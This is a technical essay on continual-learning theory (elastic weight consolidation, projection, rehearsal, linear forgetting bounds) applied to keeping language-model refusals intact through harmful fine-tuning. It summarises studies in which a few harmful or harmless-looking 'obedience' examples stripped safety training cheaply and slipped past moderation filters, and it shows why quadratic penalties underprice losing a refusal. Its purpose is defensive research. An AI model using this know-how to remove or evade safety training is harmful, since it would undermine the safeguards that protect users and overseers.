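# Catastrophic-forgetting methods and adversarial fine-tuning: what the methods assume and where they fail

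## Forgetting, safety training and harmful fine-tuning

Continual learning studies how a model can learn a series of tasks without losing its skill at earlier ones. Researchers call the abrupt loss of an old skill during training on a new one catastrophic forgetting, and they have developed many methods to prevent it. Some now apply these methods to AI safety. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular use, can undo that training. If refusing is an old skill and the fine-tuning is a new task, continual learning might offer ways to preserve the refusals. However, its methods were developed for new tasks that nobody had chosen in order to cause damage, whereas someone who wants a model without refusals will choose a task that removes them.

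### Training and forgetting

Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine these probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model fits a set of examples, and it is low when the model gives their text high probability. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, using a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

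Each training update is calculated from the current batch alone. If the batch holds legal contracts, the update lowers the loss on legal contracts, and any change to the model's French is a side effect. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explained that a network forgets task A because training on task B changes weights that task A depended on. They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own fixed order, and ordinary training on a second scrambling ruined the network's accuracy on the first. They note that forgetting does not occur when training interleaves examples from all the tasks, because the weights then settle at values that serve every task.

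Forgetting is the rise in loss on an earlier task that training on later ones causes. Researchers often measure it as the drop in accuracy on an old task from the best the model ever reached. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as a trade-off between stability (keeping old behaviour) and plasticity (the ability to learn new behaviour). A frozen model is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they penalised changes to all weights equally. The network retained the first task much better but could no longer learn the second properly.

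### Three families of method

Wang and colleagues sorted the methods into five groups, and *LibContinual* (2025), a software library that implements 19 of the methods, uses the same groups. Safety researchers have drawn mostly on the three groups that change the training procedure.

Consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, proposed by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, pulls each parameter back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer where the old task is more sensitive to that parameter. The trainer needs the old parameters and a measure of their importance, but none of the old data. The method assumes that a large network probably has a good solution to the new task close to its solution for the old one, since many different parameter settings perform equally well.

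Projection instead modifies each update. The trainer keeps a small store of old examples and computes two gradients at every step, one on the new data and one on the store. If the update for the new data would raise the loss on the old examples, the trainer subtracts the conflicting part and applies the rest. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by checking only the average loss over all the old tasks, whereas the method it built on checked each task separately. The check treats the loss as linear, so it is accurate only for very small steps.

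Rehearsal is the closest to interleaving. The trainer stores examples of the old task and mixes them into training on the new one, so that both tasks influence the parameters together. It remains among the strongest approaches, but its success depends on the size and quality of the store, according to the survey in *LibContinual*. Storing old data also takes space and can raise privacy problems. The three families overlap. Wang and colleagues observe that penalties and rehearsal both end up correcting the direction of the gradient, which projection does explicitly.

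### The discovery of 2023

Safety training comes after a language model has learned from a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, using written examples and human judgements of its answers. The protected behaviour is the behaviour that the defender wants to survive later fine-tuning, which in most of the research means the refusals. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Another model generally acts as judge, and judges and test sets differ from paper to paper, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

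In October 2023 three groups reported that fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's online service for customers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate, a strict form of attack success rate, is the share of answers given the worst rating. The table gives this rate in per cent before and after fine-tuning; an epoch is one pass through the data.

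| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 "obedience" examples, 10 epochs | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

For Llama, ten examples amounted to five training steps, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The most instructive row is the obedience examples, which renamed the model an "absolutely obedient agent" and had it carry out innocent requests with a servile preamble. None contained anything harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The last two rows concern customers who mean no harm. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for these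 results without deciding between them. The model may forget its safety training in the usual sense, or there may be a built-in tension between being helpful and refusing.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar result on eight models with released weights, from five organisations, using 100 harmful examples and less than an hour on one GPU. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of the largest model in Meta's series for under $200.

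These findings are about older models, and OpenAI is due to shut down the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026, but newer models have shown the same weakness. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, the same harmless collection, raised the attack success rate from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

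### Task one and task two

Qi and colleagues mentioned continual learning as a possible remedy but did not test it. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) does. It treats safety training as the first task, using 10,000 examples sampled from the WildJailbreak data set. Half are harmful prompts with refusals, and half are harmless prompts that look alarming, included so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The second task is training on the customer's data, which in the experiments is school mathematics, film-review classification or Python programming. The aim is to keep the loss on the safety examples about the same after the second task as before it. This makes safety preservation an ordinary two-task continual-learning problem, so any method from that field could be tried.

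The analogy holds fairly well when customers are honest. Mathematics problems and harmful requests are different prompts, one model can handle both, and refusals that vanish during training on mathematics look much like the digits that Kirkpatrick's network forgot. The analogy is a poor fit for harmful fine-tuning, in which someone chooses the data to remove the protected behaviour. The harmful examples reuse the prompts of task one, or very similar ones, but with the opposite answers, such as a fraudulent email where the safety data has a refusal.

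No setting of the parameters can fit both the safety data and the harmful data well. Elastic weight consolidation depends on finding a solution to the new task near the old one, but here any full solution to the new task destroys the old one, however near it lies. Interleaving, which prevents ordinary forgetting, here only gives the model contradictory examples. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusal examples into their set of 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above its original 1.8 per cent. Alssum and colleagues acknowledge that once the data contains harmful samples, the threat is conflict with earlier training as well as forgetting.

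They measure that conflict by the poison ratio, the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. Their default ratio of 0.1 means 500 harmful examples in a set of 5,000. The ratio is useful for comparing methods, but someone has to decide which examples are harmful. The ten explicitly harmful examples from 2023 had a poison ratio of 1. None of the filters that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of the ten obedience examples, so by that count their ratio was 0, but they did nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

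The two-task picture also omits that a person chooses the second task. Continual-learning benchmarks scramble pixels at random or take their tasks from a list, and a method succeeds if it does well on average over such sequences. An attacker, however, can try many data sets and keep the one that does the most damage. Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might search for data with entirely harmless content that weakens refusals the most, which would defeat any screening by content.

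### Who runs the training

Harmful fine-tuning happens in two settings, which give the defender very different powers. In provider-run fine-tuning, a customer uploads data and a company trains the model on its own machines. The customer controls little besides the examples. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only part of the training procedure they could set was the number of epochs. The company chooses the loss and the optimizer, can screen the data beforehand and test the model afterwards, and never hands over the weights.

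With released weights, the attacker has the model itself, because the developer published it or someone stole it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling the two settings black box and white box, and notes that a white-box attacker can alter the architecture, the loss function and the way the model produces its answers. The only limits are the attacker's own data, computing power and skill. Qi and colleagues used only part of this freedom in their Llama experiments. They kept the standard training algorithm and changed the data and a few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size.

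Continual-learning methods work only if whoever runs the training applies them. A provider that adopts one can apply it to every customer, including hostile ones, but how well it works on hostile data is an open question. Someone who holds the weights can leave out the penalty, skip the projection and delete the stored refusals, and nothing in the model prevents this. Even a method that completely prevented forgetting would not protect a released model from people who chose not to use it.

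Such people exist, and the methods are useful to them. Qi and colleagues proposed that makers of open-source training software mix safety examples into the training data by default, which would help the careless user who fine-tunes a released model on Alpaca and never checks its refusals. The developer can act against a deliberate attacker only before release, by shaping the weights to resist harmful training. This is a different kind of defence from the three families above, and the claim made for it is also different, namely that harmful training will take more time or money than the attacker has.

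OpenAI, which supplied the best-known example of the provider-run setting, is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

The methods can also be applied with any skill as the old one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order, treating general ability as the first task and safety training as the second, and uses projection to keep the model capable while it learns to refuse. An attacker with the weights could use the same procedure to protect the model's programming skill while training away its refusals. The attacker may not need to, since the models whose refusals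 Yang and colleagues removed kept their general abilities without this protection.

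## What forgetting theory proves, and the task sequences it assumes

Linear regression is the simplest model in which one can calculate forgetting exactly. It predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a parameter and adding the products. No language model works this way, but very wide neural networks behave roughly like linear models during training, and theorists usually want to understand the linear case before harder ones. Whether the resulting theorems are reassuring depends almost entirely on what they assume about the sequence of tasks.

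### Learning as projection

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, treat each task as a set of equations. Each training example gives one equation, x·w = y, where x is the input, w is the list of parameters, x·w is the model's prediction and y is the target. If a task has fewer equations than the model has parameters, infinitely many parameter settings solve it, and they form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. Gradient descent, run until the loss on the task reaches zero, ends at the solution nearest to where it started. Learning a task therefore projects the current parameters perpendicularly onto the set of that task's solutions. This projection describes ordinary training with no protection for old tasks, unlike the continual-learning methods that are also called projection.

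The set-up also assumes that the inputs have length at most 1 and that a single setting w*, again of length at most 1, solves every task in the sequence. Tasks with a common solution are called jointly solvable. Evron and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in one country after another. Streets look different in each country, but one good detector would work in all of them.

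Forgetting is the average squared error over all the tasks seen so far, measured after the last one. Each task had zero error when the model finished learning it, so any later error is forgetting. The tasks are jointly solvable, meaning w* solves every one, so no projection can move the parameters further from w*. Training starts from zero, at a distance of at most 1 from w*, so forgetting never exceeds 1.

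Two linear tasks of one equation each show how forgetting arises. The first task has input (1, 0) and target 0. The second has input (cos a, sin a), at angle a to the first, and target sin a. The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks. Training on the second task starts at (0, 0), which already solves the first, and moves the weights to the nearest solution of the second, (sin a·cos a, sin²a). The model now predicts sin a·cos a on the first task instead of 0, so its squared error there is cos²a·sin²a. This error is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and peaks at 0.25 at 45 degrees.

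The formula has two factors because the second task moves the parameters a distance of sin a, and a share cos a of that movement runs along the first input, where it changes the first prediction. If the inputs coincide, the model has nothing new to learn, so the parameters don't move. If the inputs are at right angles, the parameters move the most, but the first prediction doesn't change. Tasks with several equations have several such angles between them. Evron and colleagues proved that the first task is fully retained, for every jointly solvable choice of targets, exactly when each angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

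### A worst-case sequence of small steps

Longer sequences can cause far more forgetting. For example, the same first task can be followed by n tasks whose inputs rotate in equal steps until the last is at 90 degrees to the first. Each task's target is the one that w* = (0, 1) predicts, so all the tasks remain jointly solvable. Training on each new task multiplies the distance to w* by cos(90°/n), and the final squared error on the first task is (cos(90°/n))^(2n).

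| Tasks after the first | Turn per task | Final squared error on the first task | Sum of squared errors on the new tasks as they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9° | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.9° | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last task is the same in every row, with input (0, 1) and target 1. Learning it directly after the first task causes no forgetting, but reaching it through a hundred small steps makes the model forget the first task almost completely. At each step, the model's squared error on the next task is already only about 0.00025, so someone watching the loss on incoming data for a sudden jump would not see one.

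In this example the error is largest on the first task, and the average over all eleven tasks, shown in the third row, is only 0.39. To make the average itself approach 1, Evron and colleagues placed most of the tasks close to the first one. Their construction guarantees an average above 0.9 by placing 7,081 tasks within the first 7.4 degrees and spreading another 120 over the rest of the quarter turn. The small steps keep the parameters far from w*, and the tasks near the first end up almost at right angles to the last task, the angle at which their error is greatest. As the number of tasks k grows, the gap between the average and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, up to a constant. The construction is related to the quantum Zeno effect, in which a rapid series of measurements steers the state of a quantum system.

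So a model with no defence against forgetting can forget essentially everything it learned on earlier tasks, even when one solution fits every task perfectly and the inputs change only gradually. The result does not rule out that consolidation or rehearsal would help.

### Cyclic and random orders

The construction works only if the sequence never returns to an earlier task. Evron and colleagues also studied a fixed collection of T tasks that repeat, either in a cycle or in random order with every task equally likely at each step. In both cases, forgetting approaches zero as training continues. Their bound for random orders grows with the number of parameters d, which makes it useless for large models. With a billion parameters and small tasks, it would drop below 1 only after about nine billion steps.

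Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They proved that learning one task to completion is the same as taking a single step of stochastic gradient descent (ordinary training, with a random batch at each step) on a closely related loss. When the tasks come in random order, each step samples from the whole collection, so the sequence becomes a coarse form of interleaving. Their bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/k^(1/4), so 10,000 steps reduce it tenfold. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improves the bound to 10/k, or 0.001 after 10,000 steps. That is the best possible rate up to a constant, because on some collections of tasks forgetting falls only as 1/k, even in random order.

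The table lists the bounds for inputs and w* of length at most 1. For cyclic orders, r is the largest number of independent equations in any task in the collection. For random orders, r is the average number per task.

| Order | Upper bound on forgetting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, each task once | Nothing better than 1 | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Cyclic | The smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/2k | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
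| Random, with repetition | 9(d − r)/k | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random, with repetition | Order of 1/k^(1/4), for any d | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random, each task once | Order of 1/T^(1/4), for any d | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random, with repetition | 10/k, for any d | *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence*, 2026 |

The row for a single random pass is the most surprising, because shuffling alone makes forgetting vanish as the sequence gets longer, even though no task repeats. In the same 2025 paper, Evron and colleagues extended the fourth-root rate to linear classification, where the model sorts inputs into two classes, provided that a single classifier can separate the classes in every task.

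These bounds hold for any jointly solvable collection of tasks, including one designed by an attacker. In 2022 Evron and colleagues simulated a collection of 128 tasks built to be as bad as possible for cyclic training, and random ordering performed much better on it. An attacker who can choose the tasks but not their order therefore gains little in the long run. Harmful fine-tuning puts the attacker in a better position, because the safety training comes first and the customer's data last, even if the provider shuffles the examples within the customer's data set. To randomise that order, the provider would have to mix safety examples into the customer's training, which is rehearsal.

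The bounds also apply to an average over tasks, but the protected behaviour is a single task. If the first task in the two-task example at 45 degrees is followed by 999 copies of the second, the first copy causes all the forgetting. The error on the first task stays at 0.25, while the average over the thousand tasks is 0.00025. Shuffling the tasks usually puts the original first task somewhere in the middle, where its final error is 0.06, still hundreds of times the average error. A provider therefore cannot treat a low average as a guarantee that the protected behaviour is preserved.

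Many popular continual-learning benchmarks also draw their tasks at random, including the scrambled digits on which Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation. Evron and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that forgetting may then fade because of the random order, whatever method is being tested. They cite an experiment by Lesort and colleagues in which forgetting decreased as more random tasks arrived, even without a protective method. They suggest that gradually changing tasks would be a harder and more realistic test.

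### Why half-similar tasks often do the most damage

In the two-task example, forgetting was worst at the middle angle. Researchers have found the same pattern in more complex models, though with exceptions that matter here.

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. Each teacher had one hidden unit, and the student had two, enough to represent both teachers. They measured task similarity as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights. They derived equations that predict the student's error throughout training when inputs have very many dimensions, and simulations with 10,000 dimensions agreed closely. Forgetting was small when the teachers were identical or unrelated and much larger at intermediate similarity. They hypothesize that the student can devote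 one hidden unit to each of two unrelated teachers, but that correlated teachers are harder to separate.

Tasks can be similar in more than one way. Two tasks may need the same features but combine them differently, as when a network first sorts digits into odd and even and then into low and high. They may also combine different features in the same way, as when it counts blue squares and then red circles. Lee and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately in wider networks. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal. Relearning an identical task caused some temporary forgetting but the least in the long run. Peak forgetting was smallest when the tasks combined unrelated features in the same way.

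*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) returns to linear regression and adds model size as a variable. The second task is the first with its inputs randomly rotated in a share α of the dimensions, so α = 0 means the same task and α = 1 a complete rotation. For a model with far more parameters than equations, the expected forgetting in the worst case over first tasks, scaled by the size of the data and of the solution, is α²(1 − α)². It peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions are rotated, so a large amount of spare capacity reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. For a model with barely enough parameters to fit one task, the formula becomes 2α, and forgetting is greatest when the tasks are least similar.

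The difference arises because a random rotation in a space of very many dimensions sends almost any direction to one nearly 90 degrees away, and the two-task formula gives no forgetting at 90 degrees. In two dimensions, a random direction lies on average 45 degrees from the original, the angle that causes the most forgetting. Goldfarb and colleagues saw a similar effect in neural networks trained on handwritten digits with a central square of pixels scrambled. In a network 400 units wide, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across in a 28-pixel-wide image. In a network 20 units wide, half-scrambled and fully scrambled images caused about the same amount of forgetting.

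When two tasks alternate, the angle between them that causes the most forgetting shrinks with each cycle, because forgetting fades quickly when the tasks are very different and slowly when they are nearly identical. By the formula in the 2022 paper, this angle is about 13 degrees after ten cycles.

These results give no simple rule for judging fine-tuning data by its similarity to the safety data, but in all of them, learning the same thing again does no lasting harm. That depends on the new task having the same correct answers as the old one. The angle in Evron's formula compares only inputs, and joint solvability ensures that the targets agree. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the student has a separate output layer for each teacher, so it could still fit both even if the second contradicted the first on every input. A language model uses the same outputs for every task, so it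 can't fit both its safety training and fine-tuning data that contradicts it on the same inputs.

### Tasks with no common solution

In the simplest case of contradictory tasks, both have input 1, but the first has target 1 and the second has target −1. After learning the second task, the model predicts −1, so its squared error on the first is 4, four times the ceiling for jointly solvable tasks. The inputs are identical, so the angle between them is zero, and the similarity results predict no forgetting at that angle.

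Reordering the tasks does not help. No w* solves both tasks, so the parameters end up fitting whichever task came last. If the two alternate forever, half of the tasks at any moment have an error of 4, and the average error stays at 2. Random order gives about the same average. The proofs for cyclic and random orders rely on the distance to a common solution, so they do not apply here.

The formula of Goldfarb and colleagues already shows part of this. When a model has only just enough parameters for one task, that task has exactly one solution, so a rotated version of it generally has a different one, and the two tasks conflict. A complete random rotation then gives an expected error of 2 on their scale. Reversing every input is one of the possible rotations and gives 4, so a random second task causes, on average, half the error of the one an adversary would choose.

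Harmful fine-tuning data belongs to this class because it pairs the safety data's requests with the opposite answers. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible replies add up to at most 1, so if the refusal has probability p, the harmful answer has at most 1 − p. Training on the safety example pushes p towards 1, and training on the harmful example pushes it towards 0. The lowest combined loss is reached when each answer has probability one half, which gives a loss of about 0.69 on each example and a model that refuses half the time. In the 2025 paper, Evron and colleagues state that joint solvability rules out this situation, in which new tasks "may directly contradict" old ones.

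The two data sets rarely contain the same prompts word for word, so a model with billions of parameters could memorise a refusal for one wording and an answer for another. Strictly speaking, the tasks would then be jointly solvable, but in the linear model this helps very little. If the second input is rotated 5.7 degrees from the first and the targets stay at 1 and −1, a common solution exists, but its length is about 20 instead of 1. The bounds for cyclic and random orders scale with the square of that length, so they become 400 times weaker. After the model learns the second task, its error on the first is 3.94, compared with 4 when the tasks directly contradict each other. In any case, the defender wants the model to refuse harmful requests in general, whatever their wording, which is incompatible with answering them in general.

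An attacker can sometimes break a model's safety training with data that doesn't contradict it. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten "obedience" examples that asked for nothing harmful. One can easily imagine a model that obeys those requests and still refuses to help with a fraud, so the obedience data and the safety data are jointly solvable in principle. The damage is closer to that in the worst-case task sequences of 2022, where a common solution exists but training doesn't reach it. Linear theory cannot predict which harmless examples would do this to a language model, but it gives reason to doubt that screening out contradictory examples would be enough.

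### Drift budgets

Another body of theory drops the assumption that the tasks share a solution and instead limits how much the tasks may change. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses a setting and incurs a loss that depends on it. The loss function can shift between rounds, as when demand changes for a shop that must keep setting prices. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) introduced the variation budget, the standard form of a drift budget. This caps the sum of the shifts, measuring each by the largest change in loss at any setting. The paper defines regret as the learner's extra loss compared with choosing the best setting in every round. Its results include tight bounds on regret and the conditions under which average regret per round can fall to zero.

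*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) derives a lower bound on the regret of any strategy for a related problem, the linear bandit, in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it took and rewards depend linearly on d unknown numbers. For a drift budget B, the bound over T rounds is of the order of d^(2/3)·B^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

The proof builds a hard case by dividing the T rounds into blocks of H rounds and starting each block with a new problem. The learner incurs a regret of about d√H in each block before it has worked out the new problem, which totals about dT/√H over the T/H blocks. Shorter blocks increase this total but use more of the budget B. The shortest blocks the budget allows are about (dT)^(2/3)/B^(2/3) rounds long, and substituting this length for H gives the bound.

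Ignoring d and constants, the regret bound over a million rounds is 10,000 with a budget of 1, or 0.01 per round. A budget of 1,000 raises this to 0.1 per round. If the budget grows in proportion to time, so that B = cT, the bound is also proportional to T, so the bound per round never falls. This guarantees nothing useful, because even a learner that ignored all its data would have regret at most proportional to T. In the example of contradictory targets, a task that flips between 1 and −1 every round produces this kind of budget, because each flip changes the cost function by up to 4.

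In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2017) measured drift so that changes count less against the budget if they are brief or affect only a small part of the range of settings. They proved matching upper and lower bounds on regret for smooth loss functions with a single well-defined minimum. This finer measure of drift makes such guarantees apply more widely, but it does not change what regret measures.

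The more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to protect old behaviour is that regret compares the learner with the best setting for the current round. Suppose the target is 1 for a while and then becomes −1 for good. The total change is 4, which is small and constant, so the theory guarantees a low average regret in the long run. A learner can achieve this only by predicting −1 in nearly every later round, which leaves an error of 4 on the old task. In safety training, a model that quickly adopted the harmful answers would therefore count as a success under this theory.

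The same thing happens in the small-step sequence, where the tasks don't contradict each other. By the measure of Besbes and colleagues, restricted to settings within a distance of 1 from w*, the hundred turns of 0.9 degrees add up to a total drift of 1.57, and dividing the same rotation into a thousand smaller turns would not increase it. The learner's errors on new tasks sum to only 0.02, so its regret is tiny, yet it has forgotten 98 per cent of what it could forget. Capping drift therefore does not prevent forgetting. Evron and colleagues proved in 2025 that for jointly solvable tasks in any order, the total error on tasks as they arrive is bounded. An adversary who arranges the tasks can still make the model forget old ones, but cannot stop it from learning each new one.

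### Which result needs which assumption

| Result | Needs joint solvability | Needs cyclic or random order | Needs a drift budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting fades when tasks recur in a cycle | Yes | Yes, cyclic | No |
| Forgetting fades in random order, with or without repetition | Yes | Yes, random | No |
| Errors on new tasks have a bounded total | Yes | No | No |
| For two tasks, the middle angle is worst | Yes | No | No |
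| Forgetting after a random rotation follows an exact formula | No, but the rotation must be random | No | No |
| Average regret falls to zero | No | No | Yes |
| Forgetting can approach its ceiling of 1 | No | No | No |
| A contradiction leaves an error of 4 | No | No | No |
| Inputs at right angles to the old ones leave the old task intact | No | No | No |

The two results about damage still hold without any assumptions, because an adversary with more freedom can still use the sequences that worked under the restrictions. Evron and colleagues found total forgetting among jointly solvable tasks, and an adversary who may also choose contradictory tasks can still choose those.

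The last row is the only reassuring result about old tasks that holds however the new tasks are chosen or ordered, but it requires a strict condition on their inputs. If every new input is orthogonal to every old one, training on the new task cannot change any old prediction, whatever the new targets are. Harmful requests fail this condition because they resemble the requests in the safety data. A provider can instead impose the condition on the training procedure, by removing from each update the component that lies along the old inputs. In the linear model, this completely protects the old answers, but it also prevents the customer from ever changing the model's answer to any of those inputs, even for a good reason.

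## Elastic weight consolidation and its quadratic approximation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) allows updates along the old inputs but penalizes moving each parameter away from its old value. Training still moves a parameter if doing so lowers the new task's loss by more than it raises the penalty. How well EWC protects a refusal therefore depends on how closely the penalty matches the damage from moving the parameters.

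### Deriving the penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the price from probability theory. They treated the parameters, written θ, as an unknown quantity and asked how probable each setting is, given the data from tasks A and B. If the two data sets are independent of each other once θ is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior for task A, which contains all the information about θ in task A's data. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training.

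So far the argument is exact, and it does not require the two tasks to agree. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* that, in theory, updating the posterior one task at a time gives the same result as using all the data at once. An exact Bayesian learner would therefore behave as if it had interleaved the tasks, and given contradictory data it would settle on a compromise weighted by the number of examples. With 5,000 refusals and 500 harmful answers, the proportions in the default experiment of Alssum and colleagues, a model that treated all harmful requests alike would refuse ten times out of eleven.

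Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old parameters θ_A. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

1. Assume that training on task A ended at a minimum of the old loss, so that the slope there is zero.
2. Expand the old loss around that minimum to second order. With no slope, only the curvature term remains, ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A), where H is the matrix of second derivatives.
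3. Assume that the model predicts task A almost perfectly, and replace H with the number of old examples times the Fisher information matrix F.
4. Set every entry of F off the diagonal to zero.

Fisher information measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's output probabilities. For one parameter, it is the squared slope of the log probability of an answer, averaged over the old inputs and the answers the model would give to them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it because it equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone and never gives negative curvature. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full Fisher matrix would have 49 billion billion entries, whereas the diagonal has 7 billion.

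The trainer then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

where L_B is the loss on the new task and the sum runs over all parameters. The strength λ takes the place of the number of old examples, and the trainer usually tunes it by trial. Synaptic intelligence, a related method, uses the same kind of penalty but measures a parameter's importance by how much it contributed to lowering the loss during training on the old task.

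The derivation assumes that the old parameters are at a minimum, that the new solution lies close to them, that the cross terms are small, and that the trainer estimated the Fisher information on the right data. In ordinary continual learning, these assumptions can all be somewhat wrong without much harm, but an attacker benefits from each error.

### The price of removing one refusal

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request only by refusing or answering. Its logit z is the log odds of refusing, so the refusal probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 5, the model refuses 99.3 per cent of the time. If we treat z as the parameter, the Fisher information is the refusal probability times the answer probability, or 0.0066. The table compares the true loss on the refusal with the EWC penalty at strength 1.

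| Logit after fine-tuning | Refusal probability | True loss | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.083 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.0 | 0.33 |

Moving the refusal logit from 5 to 0 makes the model answer half the time, but the EWC penalty is only about an eighth of the true loss. At −5 the refusal is gone, and the penalty is a fifteenth of the true loss. The penalty is too small because the loss saturates. When the model is very confident, the loss is almost flat and its curvature is tiny, and EWC assumes that same curvature everywhere. The true loss steepens as the logit falls, and its curvature at 0 is 0.25, which is 38 times the value at 5. The penalty for removing a well-trained refusal is therefore small, and extra safety training that raised the logit further would make it even smaller.

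The old parameters are not at a minimum in this example either. If the right answer is always the same, the loss keeps falling as the logit grows, so no finite logit minimises it. At a logit of 5 the loss still has a slope of 0.0067, and EWC omits the corresponding linear term. For any movement of less than 2, that term is larger than the quadratic penalty. Including it would raise the penalty for moving to 0 from 0.083 to 0.117, which is still only about a sixth of the true increase in loss.

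### What a persistent gradient buys

Training with the penalty stops where the pull of the new loss equals the pull of the spring. For one parameter, that is where

pull of the new loss = λ × F × displacement

Under the quadratic penalty, a constant loss gradient g moves a parameter by g/(λF), so a parameter with small Fisher information F moves far. A benign task may produce a gradient that affects refusals by accident, but that gradient shrinks as the model learns the task. On a harmful example, the gradient on the refusal logit has a magnitude equal to the refusal probability, so it persists as long as the model has some probability of refusing.

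We can find the equilibrium in the example by balancing one harmful answer against the penalty for one refusal. The next table gives the refusal probability at equilibrium. The second column uses the true loss on the refusal instead of the penalty, as the exact Bayesian calculation would. The last column uses a common shortcut for computing the Fisher information, explained below.

| Strength λ | True old loss | EWC, Fisher 0.0066 | EWC, shortcut Fisher 0.000045 |
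|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 91% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 4% |

A strength of 10 corresponds to the 5,000 refusals and 500 harmful answers above. At this strength, the exact loss on the refusals would keep the refusal rate at 91 per cent, but the quadratic penalty lowers it to 37 per cent. The exact loss falls short of 100 per cent because the two data sets contradict each other, which no method that weighs both can avoid. The further drop of 54 percentage points comes from the quadratic approximation.

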